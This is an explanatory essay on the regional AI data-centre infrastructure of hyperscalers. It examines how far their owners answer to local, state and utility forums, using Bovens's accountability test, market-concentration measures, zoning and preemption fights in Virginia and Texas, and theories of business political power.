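# Regional AI infrastructure, concentrated economic power and democratic accountability

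## What regional AI infrastructure is and what it means to hold its owners to account

Regional AI infrastructure means the data centres, power connections, cloud services and collected data in one area on which artificial intelligence (AI) systems run. A few companies own or rent most of the computing capacity behind AI. Their choices about where to build and how much power to order affect electricity bills, land use and local budgets, including for people who may never use their products. Democratic accountability is the duty of those with power to explain their conduct to the public or its representatives, who can judge it and impose consequences. Mayors and ministers plainly owe that duty, but it is much less settled how far the owners of AI infrastructure owe it, and to whom.

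### Data centres, cloud regions and hyperscalers

A data centre is a facility that houses computers for storing, processing and transmitting data. The United States has over 5,000 of them, according to *Data Centers and Cloud Computing*, a Congressional Research Service briefing updated in November 2026. Many do ordinary work such as hosting email, websites and video. Some are used only by the organisation that owns them. Others are colocation sites, whose operators rent out floor space, power and network connections to tenants with their own machines. The largest belong to hyperscalers, companies that build and run data centres at very large scale. *Data Centers*, a guide from the engineers' professional body IEEE, gives Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft Azure as examples, and Meta builds at the same scale.

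Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing to the public over the internet, a service known as "the cloud". Customers usually pick a region and let the provider choose the building. AWS's *Global infrastructure* defines a region as a physical location with several "availability zones", each with one or more separate data centres that have their own backup power and networking. The choice of region affects speed and price, and TechTarget's *Understand AWS Regions vs Availability Zones* adds that it may change which compliance rules apply to the customer's data. Cloud regions are commercial units, and their boundaries need not match those of any county or state.

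AI has made these sites much bigger. A conventional data centre may draw 10 to 25 megawatts (MW) of power, while one that a hyperscaler builds for AI can draw 100 MW or more, according to *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. A site that draws 100 MW around the clock uses about as much electricity in a day as 80,000 average US households. Sites have grown partly because more capable models have generally needed more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more training data and more computation. A site that trains or runs these models may hold tens of thousands of specialised chips. The Congressional Research Service reports that one such chip can draw up to 1,000 watts, about four times as much as an ordinary data-centre processor. All of that energy turns into heat, and removing it takes still more power. The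 available power therefore limits how much computing a site can do, which is why the industry measures its buildings in megawatts.

Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) explain to members of Congress in *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* that grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than a data centre. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) therefore treats power as the dominant constraint on where companies build. Companies cluster in places that can supply it. Data centres use about 20 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity and about a quarter of Virginia's, according to the IEA.

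### Who decides about land, power, tax and data

No single public body decides whether and how such a site is built. In the United States, land use is mostly decided locally. A county or city sets the zoning, and its elected members vote on exceptions. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), an audit for the state legislature, found a third of the state's data centres near homes, and attributed some of those cases to inadequate planning or to exceptions that local officials had granted. A state can also take the decision away from the locality, which lawyers call preemption.

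Electricity is mainly a state matter. In the early 1900s the states gave utilities monopolies over defined territories, and in return the utilities had to serve everyone and submit their rates to a regulator, usually a utility commission. The federal government oversees wholesale power markets and interstate transmission, and regional operators run much of the high-voltage network.

Tax powers are also divided between levels of government. Thirty-eight US states offer data centres tax incentives, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2026). Virginia's sales tax exemption alone saved the industry $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Localities tax the buildings and the computers inside them, and some have cut their rates on computers to attract the industry. Rules about data tend to come from higher levels of government, such as the European Union with its data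 protection and AI laws, so a county may host servers but have no say over what they store.

The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes federal, state and local governments disputing who has the authority to approve data centres. In July 2026 New York paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale sites for up to a year. In August the governor of Texas ordered a pause until an audit of projects waiting to connect to the state's grid was complete.

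### An invented county

A hypothetical county illustrates the scale. It has 60,000 residents and a local government with revenue of $200 million a year. Its utility serves a wider territory, with 500,000 customers and a peak demand of 2,000 MW. One hyperscaler proposes to build a campus in the county.

| | Invented county or its utility today | Proposed campus | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $200 million public revenue a year | $20 billion to build | 100 years of revenue |
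| Power | 2,000 MW peak demand | 1,000 MW | half the present peak |
| People | 60,000 residents | 400 permanent jobs | one job per 150 residents |

The $20 billion does not measure what the invented county would gain, because it is the company's spending and much of it would go on equipment from elsewhere. The campus's power demand matters more. If it drew its full 1,000 MW when everyone else's demand peaked, the utility would need to supply 3,000 MW, a third of it to one customer. Running constantly at that level, the campus would use as much electricity as 800,000 average households. Real sites fill up gradually, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) notes that they often begin with a larger grid connection than they need, so the utility would have to plan for uncertain demand.

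The jobs figure is in line with JLARC's estimate that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs about 50 full-time workers, so 400 jobs would staff eight buildings. Construction temporarily employs far more people, around 1,500 on one building at its peak. The wider effect on employment may also exceed the facilities' own payroll. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* cites research finding that private employment rose by 3.5 to 5 per cent over five to six years in counties that received their first large facility.

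### A test for accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor answers. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. One can check whether a relationship meets this definition, which is narrower than the loose everyday use of "accountability", often as a synonym for openness or good behaviour.

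Scholars disagree about the last condition, the possibility of consequences. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens holds that an account differs from volunteered information because consequences are possible, even if nobody ever imposes them. They could include a fine, a forced resignation, a veto or serious damage to a reputation. On this definition transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since a company can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it. Public consultation does not count as accountability either, because it gathers opinions before a decision, whereas an account concerns past conduct. Bovens concedes that consultation and accountability are hard to separate in practice.

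Bovens had public institutions in mind, chiefly those of the European Union. Applying his test to a private company extends it, but is useful because it shows where the gaps in accountability are.

The invented county's mayor answers to the council, auditors, the courts and voters, who can end the mayor's political career. This arrangement meets every part of the test, but the penalty falls on the mayor and doesn't undo the deal. Permits give a developer rights under the rules in force on the day they are issued (Miklian 2026, *Data Center Constructions in the United States*), so voters may remove a mayor over the campus without getting rid of the campus itself.

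The utility answers to its commission through an unusually well-developed procedure. To raise its rates, a utility must open a case. The North Carolina Utilities Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the steps. The commission first decides whether the utility's expenses, such as fuel and salaries, were necessary and prudent, and it may keep some, such as lobbying costs, out of customers' bills. It then considers whether customers should pay for all the plants and lines the utility has built or bought. Finally, it sets the return that investors have the opportunity to earn. The utility must support every expense with testimony from expert witnesses. Commissions also regulate terms of service and approve the construction of power plants and lines, according to NARUC (2022), the association of state commissions.

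The utility therefore has to answer to the commission and can face financial consequences. The public has a smaller role. Residents can comment at hearings or in writing, but NARUC's *Serving the Public Interest* describes commissions as quasi-judicial bodies that must balance the rights of all parties and so do not act as the consumer's advocate. Voters elect commissioners in only 11 states, by NARUC's count; in most others the governor or legislature appoints them. A rate case concerns the utility, so the commission can use it to decide what the campus pays for power, but not whether the campus should exist or what computing it does.

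The hyperscaler meets this test only in part. Even identifying the actor can be difficult, since one company may own the site, another the servers, and a third may rent the computing. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Forums exist, but each covers only part of the project. The council considers the land, an environmental agency the backup generators, and a court whatever a plaintiff can prove. A rezoning hearing comes closest to a full account, because the council can question the company and refuse its request. In March 2026 the council of Birmingham, Alabama, held a public hearing and unanimously approved a 180-day pause on new hyperscale applications. A council has this leverage only while the company still wants something from it. Afterwards the consequences can be very small. JLARC notes that Virginia's local noise ordinances carry a maximum civil penalty of $500, which would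 be negligible to a company building a $20 billion campus.

Sometimes the company's explanation is entirely voluntary. In March 2026 President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which technology companies promise to pay the full cost of the power their data centres need. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon reportedly agreed to it, and by August over 300 organisations had signed up. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism, as Lawson and colleagues observe, so in Bovens's terms the actor faces no consequences for breaking its promise.

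Bovens's list also does not make clear who can start a forum's proceedings. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how North Carolina governs its own AI systems, distinguishes a duty that binds an agency from a right that an affected person can invoke. One of the state's frameworks directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but also states that it creates no enforceable right. The distinction also applies to infrastructure. If only a regulator can demand the campus's water or noise records, a neighbour's ability to hold the owner to account depends on whether the regulator is willing to ask for them.

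### Concentration, dependence and political power

Arguments about AI infrastructure often conflate claims about concentration, dependence and political power, which need separate evidence. Concentration is the share of a market or resource held by its few largest owners, and measuring it means finding out who owns what. Dependence is how much a region would lose if one company left or changed its terms. Political power is roughly the ability to get officials to make public decisions they otherwise would not, and scholars of business disagree about how it works.

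Each can occur without the others. In the invented county, a single company proposes everything, so ownership of the planned campus is as concentrated as it could be. Yet the county doesn't depend on that company today and would lose no existing revenue by refusing the campus. That could change. JLARC found that data centres supplied from under 1 per cent to 31 per cent of local revenue in five Virginia localities with relatively mature markets. In a $200 million budget, 31 per cent is $62 million a year. These figures cover the whole industry, so a locality could rely on data centres that heavily while ownership was spread over a dozen companies, none of which could do much damage by leaving on its own.

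Large companies also don't always get their way. A company's threat to build elsewhere works on officials who want the investment, but Miklian argues that it loses much of its force with residents who expect little from the project and would be happy to see it go. Local governments in 445 US counties had adopted 603 restrictions on data centres by October 2026, 534 of them in 2026. In November, voters rejected all 42 data centre proposals on ballots across the country, defeating some of the world's richest companies. Miklian adds that opponents have stopped only a portion of projects, and that negotiations over sites and incentives often begin in confidence, before residents hear of them.

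*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) connects market power with accountability without treating size as a wrong in itself. Writing about human rights in the European Union, Marciniak finds the risk greatest when a service matters to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and no effective review exists. Market power then becomes "private governance", meaning that a company's contracts and technical choices work like public rules. The last two of those conditions, opacity and the lack of effective review, are failures of accountability in Bovens's sense.

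### An old problem or a new one

The main question is whether controlling regional AI infrastructure gives a few companies political power that existing democratic checks do not reach and, if so, what a public authority or citizen can do about it. Two simple answers are possible.

One view is that this is an old problem with known remedies. A century ago the states also faced private companies with networks that everybody needed, and they responded with regulatory commissions, approved rates and a duty to serve. Local officials have competed for employers, and paid them incentives, for decades. On this view zoning law, rate cases and elections are adequate tools, but authorities use them too late or too timidly. Miklian's evidence on timing is consistent with this, since the communities that resisted successfully were most likely to have adopted their first restriction within six months of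 a project's announcement.

The other answer is that something has changed, because a hyperscaler can move computing work to another region even though it cannot move a finished building, whereas a utility cannot leave its territory. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes software that shifts computing away from regions with high-carbon electricity, which reduces those regions' AI revenue. The paper identifies a mismatch between "geographically bounded governance and globally optimized control systems". If that is right, a county could regulate the building competently and still have no control over the decisions that determine what the building is worth to the county.

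If the problem is old, places that use their existing powers early and well should get acceptable terms or be able to bear losing the project. Showing that the problem is new would require cases where places did this and the company still decided something important to the region without having to answer for it. In the invented county, for example, officials might make a sound zoning decision, handle the rate case carefully and collect the taxes properly. The company might then move half the campus's computing to another continent, with no forum in the county or state entitled to ask why.

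## Finding out who controls a region's infrastructure and who can refuse it

Bovens's test starts with an actor, and identifying that actor for a data centre campus can take weeks. The company that will run the computers seldom signs the first documents. Anyone tracing it has to check six roles: the landowner, the developer, the shell company that signs on their behalf, the tenant that will occupy the buildings, the power supplier, and the cloud customers who rent the computing. One company may fill several of them.

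| Role | Records to check | What they often leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Deeds, the tax assessor's parcel records | Options and contracts to buy that have not closed |
| Developer | Rezoning applications, site plans, building permits | The eventual owner of the finished building |
| Shell company | The state's company register, court filings | The parent company |
| Tenant | Air permits for generators, business property tax records, tax incentive agreements | Names in private leases and individual tax returns |
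| Power supplier | Utility commission cases, grid connection requests | Large customers' names and prices |
| Cloud customer | Public procurement contracts, filings to investors | Most private customers |

### Following the records

Deeds are a good place to start because a buyer who doesn't record one risks losing the land to a rival claim. The buyer is often a limited liability company (LLC) that exists to hold a single property, a type of shell company. The state's register gives the LLC's formation date, its address and an agent who accepts legal papers, but many states don't ask who owns it. Researchers therefore look for the same address or signature, or other repeated details, on the purchases of several neighbouring farms.

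Land-use applications provide more names. For a campus proposed in San Marcos, a Texas city between Austin and San Antonio, the applicants were Highlander SM One LLC and a local couple who owned land there. *San Marcos City Council denies data center plans* (Milliorn, 2026) named John Maberry as a person behind the LLC. The Real Deal's *Billion-dollar San Marcos data center revives bid after zoning stalemate* (2025) included a photograph of the chief executive of CyrusOne, a data centre operator. The photograph suggests that CyrusOne may be involved, but only a lease, a permit or a statement from the company would establish who was going to run the site.

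Lawsuits sometimes reveal what the registers omit. In 2026 RCM Hill LLC sued Hill County, Texas, over a one-year pause on new data centres. According to Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026), the company's complaint disclosed the project's code name (Project Aquila), its planned size (1,235 MW), and contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million. That is about $100,000 an acre, a price that strongly suggests the land was not meant for farming. The company also had planning approvals from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, and said it had worked on the project for more than 16 months. A contract to buy land need not appear in the deed records until the sale closes, so a neighbour searching them might have found nothing.

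Environmental permits help to establish a data centre's size. Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, and in the United States a large set of generators usually needs an air permit. Suppose the invented county's campus applies for 400 generators of 3 MW each, which together could supply 1,200 MW. If one in six is a spare, the company is planning for a load of about 1,000 MW. The permit also lists a legally responsible operator, who may be the tenant rather than the landowner.

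Tax records would be the best guide to who owns the computers, but individual returns are usually confidential. Some authorities publish totals. Prince William County (2025), in northern Virginia, divides its data centre revenue into real property, business equipment and fees. It also reports that its "turnkey" data centres added 240 MW of capacity, bringing the total to 862 MW.

Power contracts and cloud customers are harder to trace. A utility may have to submit a large contract to its commission, but the public version can omit the customer's name and the price. Grid operators commonly list the individual power plants waiting to connect but tend to give only totals for large customers. Hardly anyone outside a cloud provider can see who rents its machines. A county can at least list its own contracts to find out which provider hosts its payroll, emergency dispatch and water billing. Officials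 who have signed nondisclosure agreements may know more than they are free to tell.

### Four measures of control

Once the companies are identified, four measures describe how much each one controls. In the invented county, two smaller operators already run data centres in the utility's territory, one of 150 MW and one of 100 MW. The campus would pay the county $62 million a year on top of the $200 million the county already receives.

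| Measure | Formula | Invented county with the campus at full load |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity | Company's data centre MW ÷ all data centre MW in the region | 1,000 ÷ 1,250 = 80% |
| Share of electricity demand | Company's demand ÷ total demand | 1,000 ÷ 3,000 = 33% of the peak |
| Share of public revenue | Company's taxes and fees ÷ all local public revenue | $62m ÷ $262m = 24% |
| Cost of switching | (Yearly loss × years to replace it) + one-off costs − sums recovered | ($62m × 3) + $40m − 0 = $226m |

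A company's share of a region's capacity depends on whether one counts its grid connection, the load its computers can draw or the load they draw today. A map that mixes these measures will be misleading. If the campus were running only 400 MW, its share of the region's operating capacity would be 62 per cent, but its share of grid connection capacity would still be 80 per cent.

A data centre's share of a utility's electricity also depends on the measure used. Peak demand determines how many plants and lines the utility needs, while energy over the year determines how much power it sells. Data centres draw power almost constantly, while household demand varies. If the utility's other customers averaged 1,200 MW over the year and peaked at 2,000 MW, a campus drawing 1,000 MW around the clock would take a third of the peak but 45 per cent of the energy. A site with its own gas plant and no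 grid connection would not appear in the utility's figures.

Data centres' share of public revenue can change with the tax rate, even if nobody builds anything. Prince William County raised its tax rate on data centres' computer equipment by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2024, from $2.15 to $3.70 per $100 of assessed value. A researcher comparing revenue in the two years would need to separate the effect of the higher rate from that of new equipment.

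The cost of switching comes closest to measuring dependence, but it is also the least certain of the four. The table assumes that the county needs three years to replace the lost revenue and has spent $40 million on roads and water mains that nobody else needs. If a new occupant arrived after one year, the cost would fall from $226 million to $102 million. A deposit from the company would reduce it further. The same formula works for a cloud customer. If the county moved its own records to another provider, most of the cost would be the one-off expense of transferring the data, rewriting software and paying both providers during the changeover. Such costs are one reason the European Union has examined whether the largest cloud companies act as "gatekeepers" that businesses cannot easily avoid.

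### Why concentration is not dependence

Economists often reduce a set of market shares to a single number, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). One squares each company's percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large companies much more weight than small ones. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split evenly among a hundred companies scores 100. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated. In the invented region, once the campus is built, the index is 80² + 12² + 8² = 6,400 + 144 + 64 = 6,608.

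The worldwide cloud market looks far less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives estimates by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26 per cent, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. Oracle and Alibaba had 4 each, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) had 3, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce had 2 each. The squares of these shares add up to 1,346. This is a lower bound, because the nine companies hold only 78 per cent of the market. If no other company has more than about 1 per cent, the remaining 22 per cent can add at most about 22 points. Rounding matters more, since a true Amazon share of 25.5 per cent would by itself lower the total by 26 points.

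The regional figure measures megawatts in one utility's territory, while the worldwide figure measures spending on cloud services wherever the machines are. A county with one large site would still have reason for concern if the worldwide index were low. A high regional index need not be a problem for a local business that can rent computing from another continent.

Neither measures dependence. The HHI uses only proportions, so three operators with 10 MW, 1.5 MW and 1 MW would also score 6,608, though few people in the region would notice if all three closed. The invented region would have scored 5,200 before the campus arrived, because its two operators split a small market 60 to 40. Twelve equal owners would score only 833 even if a county relied heavily on them, and a slump could hit all twelve at once.

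A concentration index can fall while reliance on the largest providers grows, as happened in the worldwide market between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Amazon lost three points of market share and Google gained three, and the sum of the squared market shares of the five largest providers fell from 1,435 to 1,325. But the market grew 55 per cent, to $168 billion a quarter, so customers' quarterly spending with Amazon, Microsoft and Google together rose from roughly $67 billion to $102 billion.

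The index also depends on the tracing described above. If the hyperscaler were leasing the 150 MW site from its owner, which the deeds would not show, it would control 92 per cent of the region's capacity, and the index would be 8,528.

### Loudoun County and Ireland

Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, claims the highest concentration of data centres in the world. Sowers (2026), in *Virginia pushes back on data centers*, reports that the county expects them to produce $1.3 billion in tax revenue this year. Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) puts their share of the county's tax revenue at almost 40 per cent.

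Other figures differ, partly because they use different denominators. The county administrator gave 38 per cent of general fund revenue when presenting the 2026 budget. *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025), a presentation from the county's economic development office, added that the buildings stand on less than 3 per cent of the county's land. Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), a citizens' analysis, arrives at 45 per cent by counting local taxes alone, and attributes 69 per cent of the growth in the county's tax revenue to data centres.

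Loudoun's large share of revenue from data centres amounts to dependence because that revenue shrinks over time. Computers lose value as they age, and the tax on them falls too, so the county has needed to keep approving new buildings to keep its income steady. Meanwhile it has cut property taxes by about 30 per cent in a decade and spent the money on schools and roads. If the county refuses the next site, its income comes under pressure even if no company leaves or threatens to. The county has set up a stabilisation fund, to be financed mostly by data centre taxes, but its chief tax assessor told Marketplace that the fund was meant to cover errors in revenue estimates. That would help in a bad year but much less in a long decline. Some residents would accept the cost of refusing. One retired teacher said she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop the construction. The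 Loudoun Coalition describes the county's new fiscal strategy as an attempt to stop the rise in dependence, which suggests that officials see the problem too.

Ireland's best figures are on electricity. Its Central Statistics Office (CSO) reported in July 2026 that data centres used 7,663 of the 32,986 gigawatt-hours metered in 2025. That is 23 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2015 and more than the 18 per cent used by urban households. Data centres accounted for about three quarters of the growth in metered consumption over the decade.

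The source data have no separate category for data centres, so the statisticians identify them by searching for the names of known operators, reading industry reports and looking into unusually heavy users, much as a county researcher does. The published share covers the whole industry, so by itself it measures how much of the system data centres use, but not how concentrated that use is among companies.

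### Who has the power to refuse

Public authority needs to be mapped separately, because the body with the most at stake may have no power to refuse a project. Zoning is the most direct veto where it exists. Where the rules allow data centres "by right", a developer who meets the standards can build without a vote. Loudoun ended by-right approval in March 2025 and now requires a special exception, according to Piedmont Environmental Council's *Data Centers in Loudoun*, so its elected board can turn a project down.

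A council can sometimes block a project that needs land it doesn't yet govern. The San Marcos campus lay partly outside the city, and the developer asked the council to annex and rezone the site. The Austin Chronicle reported that the council was not voting on a construction permit. Its refusal of the land-use changes in February 2026 still stopped the plan as proposed, with five buildings of about 76 MW each.

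A utility commission cannot reject a campus on land-use grounds, but it can make the campus more expensive or delay the equipment the campus needs.

Tax decisions are an even weaker way to refuse a project. In March 2026 the commissioners of Brazoria County, Texas, rejected a tax abatement for a $3.5 billion campus, but CRE Daily's *Texas Data Center Moratoriums Spread as Backlash Grows* reports that observers still expect it to go ahead. States control the larger incentives. In June Virginia adopted the first statewide tax tied to data centres' electricity use but kept their sales tax exemption (Taylor 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). In Loudoun, the county collects the property tax while the state forgoes most of the sales tax, so the county board has little reason to consider the state's loss when weighing a new site.

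State legislatures can change all of these powers. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counts 47 data centre measures that became law in the states' 2026 sessions by the end of July. Sixteen imposed new regulations, nine reduced existing incentives, and two, both from April 2025, increased incentives.

### Preemption and the federal permitting law

A legislature can expressly preempt local power, or a court can strike down a local rule that conflicts with state or federal law. Congress has preempted local zoning before. Reason magazine cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which limited local governments' power to obstruct mobile phone towers. But the magazine expects state preemption to give data centres little help, because governors who once courted the industry are now restricting it.

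On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which sets tighter deadlines for federal environmental reviews and permits and gives developers more protection from lawsuits. The act leaves most decisions about data centres with state and local authorities. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) explains that the vast majority of projects are on private land, so their developers need approval from these authorities rather than from federal agencies. The act also promises local authorities technical help in assessing projects, and it requires large data centres to bear infrastructure costs that might otherwise be added to household bills, though the details remain unclear.

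The act does reduce states' ability to challenge projects over water quality and to delay certain interstate transmission lines. This preemption affects the data center itself only indirectly. In the invented county, the council could still refuse to rezone the land. But if the county approved the campus, the state might no longer be able to delay the line that supplies it. Since electricity is the main constraint on where companies build, building transmission lines faster could also bring more proposals to places that have never had one. *Trump signs energy permitting overhaul into law* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the act has prompted concern in Loudoun about further growth and utility costs.

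Local opponents can still use their votes. Liu and colleagues count at least 17 outright bans among the local measures that voters passed in November, and newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states had campaigned on pausing or restricting development.

### The dispute over San Marcos's ban

Texas has the clearest test of how much a locality can refuse. On 16 June 2026 the San Marcos council voted 4–3 to define data centres in its land code and exclude them from every zone in the city (Ma, 2026, *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers*). San Marcos could try this because it is one of 352 "home-rule" cities in Texas, which may write their own zoning codes.

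State senator Paul Bettencourt, who leads the Texas Senate's committee on local government, has promised a challenge to the zoning change on two grounds. He calls the change a "de facto ban" that breaks House Bill 2559, a 2025 law that limits moratoriums on certain kinds of property development to 180 days. The second ground is a 2023 law, called the "Death Star" law by critics, that bars cities from making rules that contradict state law.

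The moratorium argument looks weaker. Land-use experts told Ma that House Bill 2559 doesn't apply, since the council amended its zoning code rather than suspending applications. The 2023 law is the greater danger to the ban. Robert Paterson, a planning professor at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks courts could uphold a ban that fits the city's long-range plan, but concedes that the law in theory pulled back home-rule powers. Nobody is sure how far, and council members said no court had tested the law. Bettencourt says no court has ever upheld a ban on any kind of development. The city had no data centre proposals within its limits when it voted, so developers may have no obvious loss to sue over. Bettencourt expects the state to act if no developer sues.

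Other cities have avoided the risk. Lockhart has confined data centres to heavy industrial land in two areas and also wants to require special permits, which it hopes will have the effect of a ban without the lawsuit. Kerrville requires developers to disclose their cooling systems and water use. Preemption can thus shape local rules before any court has ruled, because a small city may not be able to afford a lawsuit to test whether its rules are legal.

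Counties are in a weaker position. Bettencourt told KERA News (2026) that House Bill 2559 did not mention counties "because they don't have the right" to impose such moratoriums. Hill County withdrew its moratorium after RCM Hill sued for $100 million. Hood County's commissioners twice failed to pass one, and developers have sued the county twice, once after it rejected a plan that lacked information on matters such as its water source, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Nearly half of the 248 data centres planned in Texas would be on unincorporated land, outside any city, where only county governments are in charge locally. Ma reports that legislators will probably decide in their next session whether to give counties more authority or take authority away from cities. Tennessee's legislature faces a similar choice in January.

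The invented county's powers could therefore differ by state, even with the same campus and the same 80 per cent share of capacity. Under rules like Loudoun's, its elected board could reject the company's application for a special exception. On unincorporated land in Texas, the county could refuse a tax abatement and ask questions about water, but the company might still build.

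## Judging whether control brings political power and whether the problem is new

A company with 80 per cent of a region's data centre capacity plainly has economic power there, but not necessarily political power. Political scientists have described several ways that economic power can become political power. Officials may give way because the company could invest elsewhere, or awkward questions may never reach a public meeting. A government may come to rely on the company's taxes. The company may also spend money on elections and lobbying. Most of these arguments predate cloud computing, and critics have objected to them for decades. Votes in the United States in November 2026 tested some of them unusually directly.

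### The threat to invest elsewhere

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, gave this argument its best-known form in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private companies decide where to invest and whom to hire. Voters blame officials when those decisions go badly, but officials can't order a company to invest, so they have to induce it. Business therefore has what he called a "privileged position", because officials attend to its needs even without lobbying. Lindblom's article "The Market as Prison" (1982) added that the punishment for unwelcome reform is automatic. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) explains that many reforms set off unemployment or a sluggish economy, which holds back change without stopping it completely. This can happen without any planning, because each company only has to notice that the reformed place has become less profitable.

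The argument also applies to regions. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland uses it to explain the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a factory.

The threat of leaving can sway officials even if nobody makes it. Suppose the invented county wants the company to cool the campus with recycled water, which would cost the company $15 million a year, and that its best alternative site would cost it an extra $25 million a year. The company would accept the condition rather than leave, but only the company knows the $25 million figure. If officials guess that it is $5 million, they will drop the condition before the first meeting, and the minutes will record no pressure.

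This makes the power hard to detect, and also easy to imagine where it doesn't exist. Supporters argue that data centres bring long-overdue growth and tax revenue to stagnant regions (Fortune, 2025). A council that accepts a campus because it wants $62 million a year for schools has made a trade. If that counted as submission, so would accepting any good offer. The recycled water example is a better test, because officials who give up a condition that they think is right, and that the company could easily afford, have deferred to the company in Lindblom's sense.

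Companies depend on governments too. Lindblom accepted this, and The New York Review of Books, in its review of his 1977 book, reported the rule that markets exist only under "the protection and patronage of political authority". *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) discusses research by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan on this mutual dependence. Irish governments of every kind have had to consider what American technology companies want, and those companies have come to rely on Ireland's tax policy and on its government's efforts to defend them in Brussels. Hungary's government courted German carmakers while it imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks. The power of foreign investors therefore varied with how much the country's growth depended on the particular company.

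Construction also changes the bargain. Before it starts, the company can walk away at little cost. Afterwards the company has invested $20 billion, and the county can regulate more boldly. Scholars of foreign investment call this the "obsolescing bargain". The idea applies well to mines and oil wells but less well to data centres, because computers wear out and the company decides when to replace them. Suppose three quarters of the campus's $62 million comes from tax on computers that lose a fifth of their taxable value each year. If the company puts off replacing them for three years, that part of the revenue falls from $46.5 million to about $24 million without the company closing anything.

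Rival builders can weaken the threat. If a second hyperscaler wants the same land and offers to use recycled water, officials no longer need to guess what the first would tolerate. Culpepper describes a similar division among British banks after the 2008 crisis. Once the government had clearly decided on harsh structural reform, the large banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought for its own position. A county can use such divisions only if more than one builder is interested, and builders that compete for land may still all want cheap power and low taxes.

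### Matters that never reach the agenda

In 1949 East Chicago, a steel city in Indiana, adopted an ordinance against air pollution. Its neighbour Gary, which was just as dirty, did not adopt one until 1962. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson, another political scientist, tried to explain the delay. U.S. Steel had founded Gary in 1906 and still dominated it, whereas East Chicago had several large employers. Crenson found little sign that the company had fought an ordinance. It mostly stayed out of the debate, and its reputation for power was enough to keep others from raising the issue. Crenson then compared 51 American cities and found that air pollution tended to receive less attention where local leaders thought industry was more powerful.

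The conclusion depends on explaining why something did not happen, which some political scientists thought nobody could do reliably. Crenson answered them by comparing similar cities, but Gary and East Chicago differed in other ways, including the strength of their party organisations. More recently, Szymanski (2025) offered a different kind of explanation in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio* for why New Jersey built much stronger controls than Ohio after the Second World War, although both states were heavily industrialised and worried about their competitiveness. Szymanski points to the institutions each state had inherited and how they shaped its bureaucracy. By the same reasoning, a county may never debate its data centres because its council is frightened, or because it has only one overworked planner.

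Delay has costs whichever explanation is right. Hurley, in *Environmental Inequalities*, traces how unequally the harm from Gary's industry fell on its residents.

Culpepper's theory puts less weight on reputation than Crenson's and more on public inattention. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) compares the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules decide who controls large companies, but few people base their votes on them, and organised managers usually got what they wanted. Their main tools were lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, which Culpepper considers more important than campaign donations. Executive pay drew more public attention, and managers had less control there. The book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up",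 where salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

The theory predicts that, in any region with data centres, companies should do worse on questions that draw angry residents to public meetings than on the wording of a cloud contract. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, add that public attention is socially constructed, so campaigners, journalists and companies can all work to make an issue more or less prominent. A confidentiality agreement with local officials is one way to keep an issue quiet. Public attention is also a limited remedy because people can follow only a few issues at once. Culpepper notes that publicity disciplines governments only when voters get the same news, which has become less common.

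### Revenue dependence

A different argument is about what a government needs from its citizens. A state that relies on taxes has to keep its people productive and reasonably willing to pay. Political scientists call a state that lives on outside income instead, typically from oil, a "rentier state". Its citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, and it can use the outside income to keep important groups loyal.

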